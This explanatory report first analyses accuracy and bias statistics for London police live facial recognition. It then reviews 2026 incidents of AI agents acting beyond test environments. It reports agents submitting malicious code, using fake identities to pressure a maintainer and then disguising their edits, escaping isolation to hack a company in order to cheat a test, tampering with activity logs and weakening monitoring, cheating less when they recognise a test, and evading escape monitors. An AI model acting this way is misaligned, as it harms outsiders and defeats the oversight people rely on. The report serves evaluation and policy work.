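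The trials also have to be independent, but repeated walks by the same person are not. Seven of NPL's 405 volunteers accounted for all 12 false matches at a threshold of 0.60. There were no false matches at 0.64, including among the 60 Black women, who made about 600 passes. Treating every pass as independent gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, but counting each woman once gives 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. The Met's current watchlist is about a tenth as long as NPL's, so the upper bound for the Met's use would be between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. NPL's test alone cannot show that the system meets that standard for Black women.

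The Met's records provide some of this missing information. If Black women made up 5% of the three million faces scanned in a year, and all ten false alerts were for them, their false alert rate would still be only 1 in 15,000.

### Whether errors fall equally on different groups

The Metropolitan Police says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that independent testing confirms consistent performance across demographic groups. That claim is stronger than NPL's findings. At a threshold of 0.60, NPL found no statistically significant differences between sexes or ethnic groups, but it did find some in recognition by age. The software recognised people under 21 on 84% of passes and people over 42 on 93%. NPL attributed the lower figure partly to crowding, since most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day. NPL counts a system as equitable if it finds no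 significant difference, so a smaller test would be easier to pass because it is less able to detect differences.

Two of the results on ethnicity were borderline. The software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. NPL made many such comparisons, and one or two could easily come this close to significance by chance. Of the seven people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.60, four were Asian, three were Black and none were White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If errors fell on all groups in proportion to their passes, the chance of seven errors without a White person would be about 0.55^7, or 1.5%. This pattern was picked out after seeing the results, which makes it look more convincing than it is. But at a threshold of 0.56, which produced more errors, 22 of the 33 people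 falsely matched were Black and three were White, a statistically significant imbalance.

Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, concluded that the software is biased and that the police only reduce the effect through their choice of settings. This is a fair reading of the results at low thresholds. The police can reply that the setting is what matters to the public, because unfair alerts will be very rare if the software hardly ever gives a false alert.

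Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the 2025 report were for Black people, according to the BBC. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the ethnic makeup of the people scanned. Eight or more of the ten false alerts would be for Black people by chance about 5% of the time if half the people scanned were Black, but about 0.2% of the time if 30% were. The log does not record the ethnicity of the crowd, so outsiders cannot check the Met's claim.

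Even unbiased software could produce an imbalance in false matches between ethnic groups, because people are more likely to be confused with someone of their own ethnic group. If a watchlist contains many Black men, Black men in the crowd face more possible false matches. NPL used equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces, which real watchlists do not have.

Results for one product do not apply to another. With Corsight's system, Black men had the highest recognition rate (94%) and White men the lowest (86%), though these differences were not significant either. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also used the volunteers' images to test the software that searches the national police database after a crime. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, acknowledges bias in that software in its *Summary* of the results and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

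### Arrests, crime and the critics' case

The police defend the technology mainly by citing arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. None of the false alerts that year led to an arrest. Of the ten people wrongly flagged, officers spoke briefly to six and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

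South West Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false facial recognition match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

Arrests also do not show what the cameras added, because police might have found some of the people arrested anyway. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned more than 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests, and that the Met planned to extend them to the West End. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Without figures from a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell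 how much of that fall the cameras caused.

Accurate software can also be of little use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

The critics' main objection would remain even if the software made no mistakes. Big Brother Watch says in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that the technology treats millions of innocent people like suspects, and that most of the people it flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police had other reasons to check some of these people. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, they used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Accuracy tests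 cannot settle whether such checks justify the loss of privacy from scanning everyone at a carnival.

### The law in 2026

Thompson challenged the Met's policy in court. In 2026 the court found that the policy complied with human rights law and contained clear and effective safeguards. The Met can therefore continue using live facial recognition, but Britain does not yet have a specific law governing it. Police rely on general powers, data protection and equality law, and official guidance.

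The government proposed a dedicated law in November 2026, after a public consultation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and a new independent oversight body, which could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police could use live facial recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present, and would have to use technology that had passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Police Reform Bill would make the changes, and that the current oversight commissioner supports a new framework but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

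The bias tests will need a minimum number of people from each group to be informative. To show with 95% confidence that a group's false alert rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 people from that group to pass the cameras without a false alert. With a watchlist ten times the normal length, as in NPL's study, about 300 people would be enough, which is still five times the number of Black women who took part.

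## AI agents tested on the live internet in 2026

Like the passers-by in the London police trials, people on the internet can become part of an AI test without volunteering. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by using software, for example to browse websites, run code or send messages. In 2026, agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked a public software project and several companies' systems during tests. Agents also took unwanted actions on government websites. The organisations responsible reported little lasting harm, but they discovered some incidents only months later.

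### Why evaluators use the live internet

Evaluators can build copies of websites on a closed network, but a copy contains only what its builders thought to include. Suppose a city copies its permit page to test an agent that renews parking permits. The agent may look for advice on a residents' forum, download a program that reads scanned documents, or email the permit office with a question. In the copy, these steps fail or get an invented reply, so the city learns little about what the agent does when it takes steps the builders did not expect.

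Testing hacking ability is another reason to give agents internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what criminals could do with advanced models, and criminals would have the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute therefore gave agents live access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both were common practice among evaluators of the most advanced models.

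Realistic surroundings might also make a model less likely to recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

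A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as usual. Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test affects what they do. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, reviewers linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct a test score for the effect of awareness without that estimate.

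In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognises as a test could reveal only about a fifth of its cheating.

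### The July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI tested agents built on seven models by having them search for a protected piece of data in simulated computer networks. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on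 people being vigilant rather than on any technical barrier.

The overall rate was ten runs in 122 (8%), but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs in 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and one in 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions, but they shared only 44 runs, about nine each. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time, so each one's lack of incidents is weak evidence that it was safer.

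AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The agents persisted with a very hard task, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to conclude that it had no solution within the permitted limits. Agents also attacked outsiders in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the attacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the evaluators had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI also admits that it judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

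The test used a nearly impossible task with the filters off, so it is a poor guide to how often agents attack strangers in ordinary use. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

### What the agent stated and what it did

Although it had live internet access, Mythos 5 did not believe its targets were real, and during the attack it described them as invented characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this belief explained the model's behaviour by replaying the incident at AISI with a simulated internet, so that nothing could reach anyone outside.

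The researchers started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, let the agent continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm somebody. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

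Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

A benchmark of questions about right and wrong conduct would therefore have given Mythos 5 a misleadingly good score, much as medical exams did for the chatbots in the Oxford trial. The model's reasons for attacking were often poor. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that they were an AI, although many human programmers use them.

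Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks, but its reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, which may partly explain the improvement. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. This is sensible because some models also do so in real use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

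### Tests connected by mistake

AISI intended its agents to have internet access, but Anthropic did not intend this in four of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during these tests, which one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner caused this.

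In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The models' actions were more excusable than in AISI's test because their instructions were false.

In OpenAI's best-known incident, its agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known escape of this kind. The agents gained internet access and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

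These incidents call for different remedies. AISI needed to restrict access that it had granted, Anthropic needed to check that its tests were offline, and OpenAI needed stronger isolation.

### Government websites and routine work

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little police time. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

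An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. According to Information Age, the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's October review covers routine work by its own staff as well as tests. In a cybersecurity test, evaluators remove safeguards and ask the agent to break into something. An agent doing routine work has no such instruction, so misbehaviour there is better evidence of what customers might experience. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents, during routine work, tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents did not target third parties in those cases, but an agent that escapes monitoring inside a company could later harm people outside it without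 anyone noticing.

### How long detection and notice took

The delays ranged from days to months.

| Incident | When it happened | When people learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | By 19 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July |
| Attack on a software project in AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | AISI detected it on 28 July and published a report on 4 August |
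| False police tip | July | Detection and reporting took about two months |
| Medicare portal breach | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| Attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August and published it on 9 September |

AISI and OpenAI found the first two cases quickly because somebody noticed unusual activity while the tests were still running. At AISI, the security team saw data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. By then, the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself.

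Anthropic found the January incident by searching old records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts that the company believed could involve internet access, but missed a set that included this case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further cases "of similar or worse severity".

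That wording does not rule out less serious incidents, and Anthropic reported some a month later. Such a search also misses anything the first scan does not flag. In addition, Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots. The search was still much better than none, because people could not have read even the 9.2 million.

### What laboratories and evaluators disclosed

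AISI published the most useful account for other evaluators because it reported the number of runs, a count of the actions, and its own mistakes. It told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI and Anthropic later analysed the transcripts independently and published their findings on the same day. They are sharing transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, for outside review.

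Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four cybersecurity incidents. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. But apart from AISI, the organisations that disclosed the incidents had also developed the agents, and they largely decided what to search for, how serious it was and when to announce it. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable".

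Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers usually start too late. Developers often give them only the final version of a model shortly before release, whereas the Hugging Face incident occurred much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that evaluates AI, wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees. It would benefit from contracts for this work, but its point about timing is sound because testing a finished model cannot prevent harm done during development.

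AISI is working with developers on shared technical practices, which could later inform formal standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements.

### Whether EU law covers these tests

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month.

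Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exclusion for research covers these tests. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, so the dispute is about a test that its designers meant to confine to a test environment but that affected people outside it.

The companies can point out that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody at Anthropic planned to test Claude on the company whose website it attacked. If an accident alone ended the exclusion, researchers could not know beforehand which rules applied to them.

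The opposing argument is stronger on policy. Lawmakers can safely exempt laboratory work because it does not affect the public, but that reason no longer applies once an agent attacks somebody's website. A broad exclusion would also reward poor containment. A developer that carefully planned a trial on the public could owe legal duties to the people involved, while one that mistakenly left its test network connected to the internet would owe no duties under the Act to the people affected.

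The answer may differ between incidents, because a test with deliberate internet access, like AISI's, is harder to describe as a simulation than one that a partner connected to the internet by mistake. The exclusion is also a weak defence for models already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Even without the exclusion, companies might not need the testing plan and consent forms of Article 60, which cover only high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are more relevant. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All the incidents in the table happened before that date, which may give the companies another argument.

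Other laws still apply when an agent breaks into a computer, but these offences usually require intent, which is hard to prove against a developer that believed its test was offline.

### Safer ways to test agents

Evaluators can reduce the risk to outsiders in several ways, most of which make the test less realistic.

| Option | Protection for outsiders | Realism given up |
|---|---|---|
| Better replicas | Nothing reaches them | Unscripted people and sites; the model may recognise the copy |
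| Consenting partner sites | Owners agree beforehand | The variety of the open web; staff expect the agent |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can reach or change very little | What the agent would choose to do with free access |
| Live logging and blocking | Evaluators can stop some harmful actions | Little, unless the agent learns of the monitor |
| Named contact | Faster notice and repair | None, if the agent cannot see it |

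Better replicas have advantages beyond safety. Järviniemi and colleagues could change one fact at a time and repeat the same moment many times, which would be unethical with a real maintainer. They also built 100 simulated scenarios and found that other models attempted the same kind of attack. Evaluators could therefore reproduce the behaviour without the live internet, though they knew what to look for only because of a live incident. The main weakness is that newer models recognise simulations more easily, so evaluators will have to keep improving their replicas.

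**Partner sites** have real software and real staff. For example, a software project could agree to receive an agent's code, and its maintainers would know to refuse anything suspicious. They would probably check more carefully than usual, so the test would underestimate how often an attack succeeds. Consent helps only if the agent stays on the partner's site. In AISI's test, the agent chose its own target, so nobody could have asked for the target's consent in advance.

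Evaluators can address that problem by narrowing an agent's permissions. If the agent needs the internet only to download tools, they can allow a short list of download sites and block it from posting or logging in anywhere else. With these limits, however, a test of hacking ability may underrate a model that would be more dangerous with the access a criminal has.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. Three attacks support that warning because they occurred despite an explicit instruction not to attack.

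AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), before resuming it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Evaluators must now justify internet access for each test, whereas they previously granted it by default.

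Live logging lets evaluators see what an agent is doing in time to stop it, if a person or program can act on the log. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Monitors of this kind are becoming less reliable. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so if it made an attempt in all the others, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its written reasoning, and it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated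 steps.

Reading the agents' reasoning as well should help, but OpenAI found that agents wrote much less of it when told about a monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. Logging is therefore useful alongside narrow permissions, but relying on it in their place is risky.

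A named contact would help after something has gone wrong, because a maintainer who receives strange code or a police force that receives a strange tip could ask the evaluator whether it came from a test. Including the contact details in the agent's messages would change how recipients treated the messages and reveal to the agent that it was in a test. Evaluators could avoid this by registering the details with hosting companies and network operators, who would pass on complaints. The contact is no use to people who never notice that an agent has affected them, so evaluators must still search their own logs and notify those people. These people, unlike participants in a US agency's pilot, have had no chance to opt out.

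Evaluators can combine these measures according to what they want to learn. They could run most tests in replicas, let an agent read and download from a short list of live sites when the replica is too limited, and allow it to post or log in only on partner sites. With this approach, they could use only simulation to find out how an agent treats strangers when nothing restrains it.
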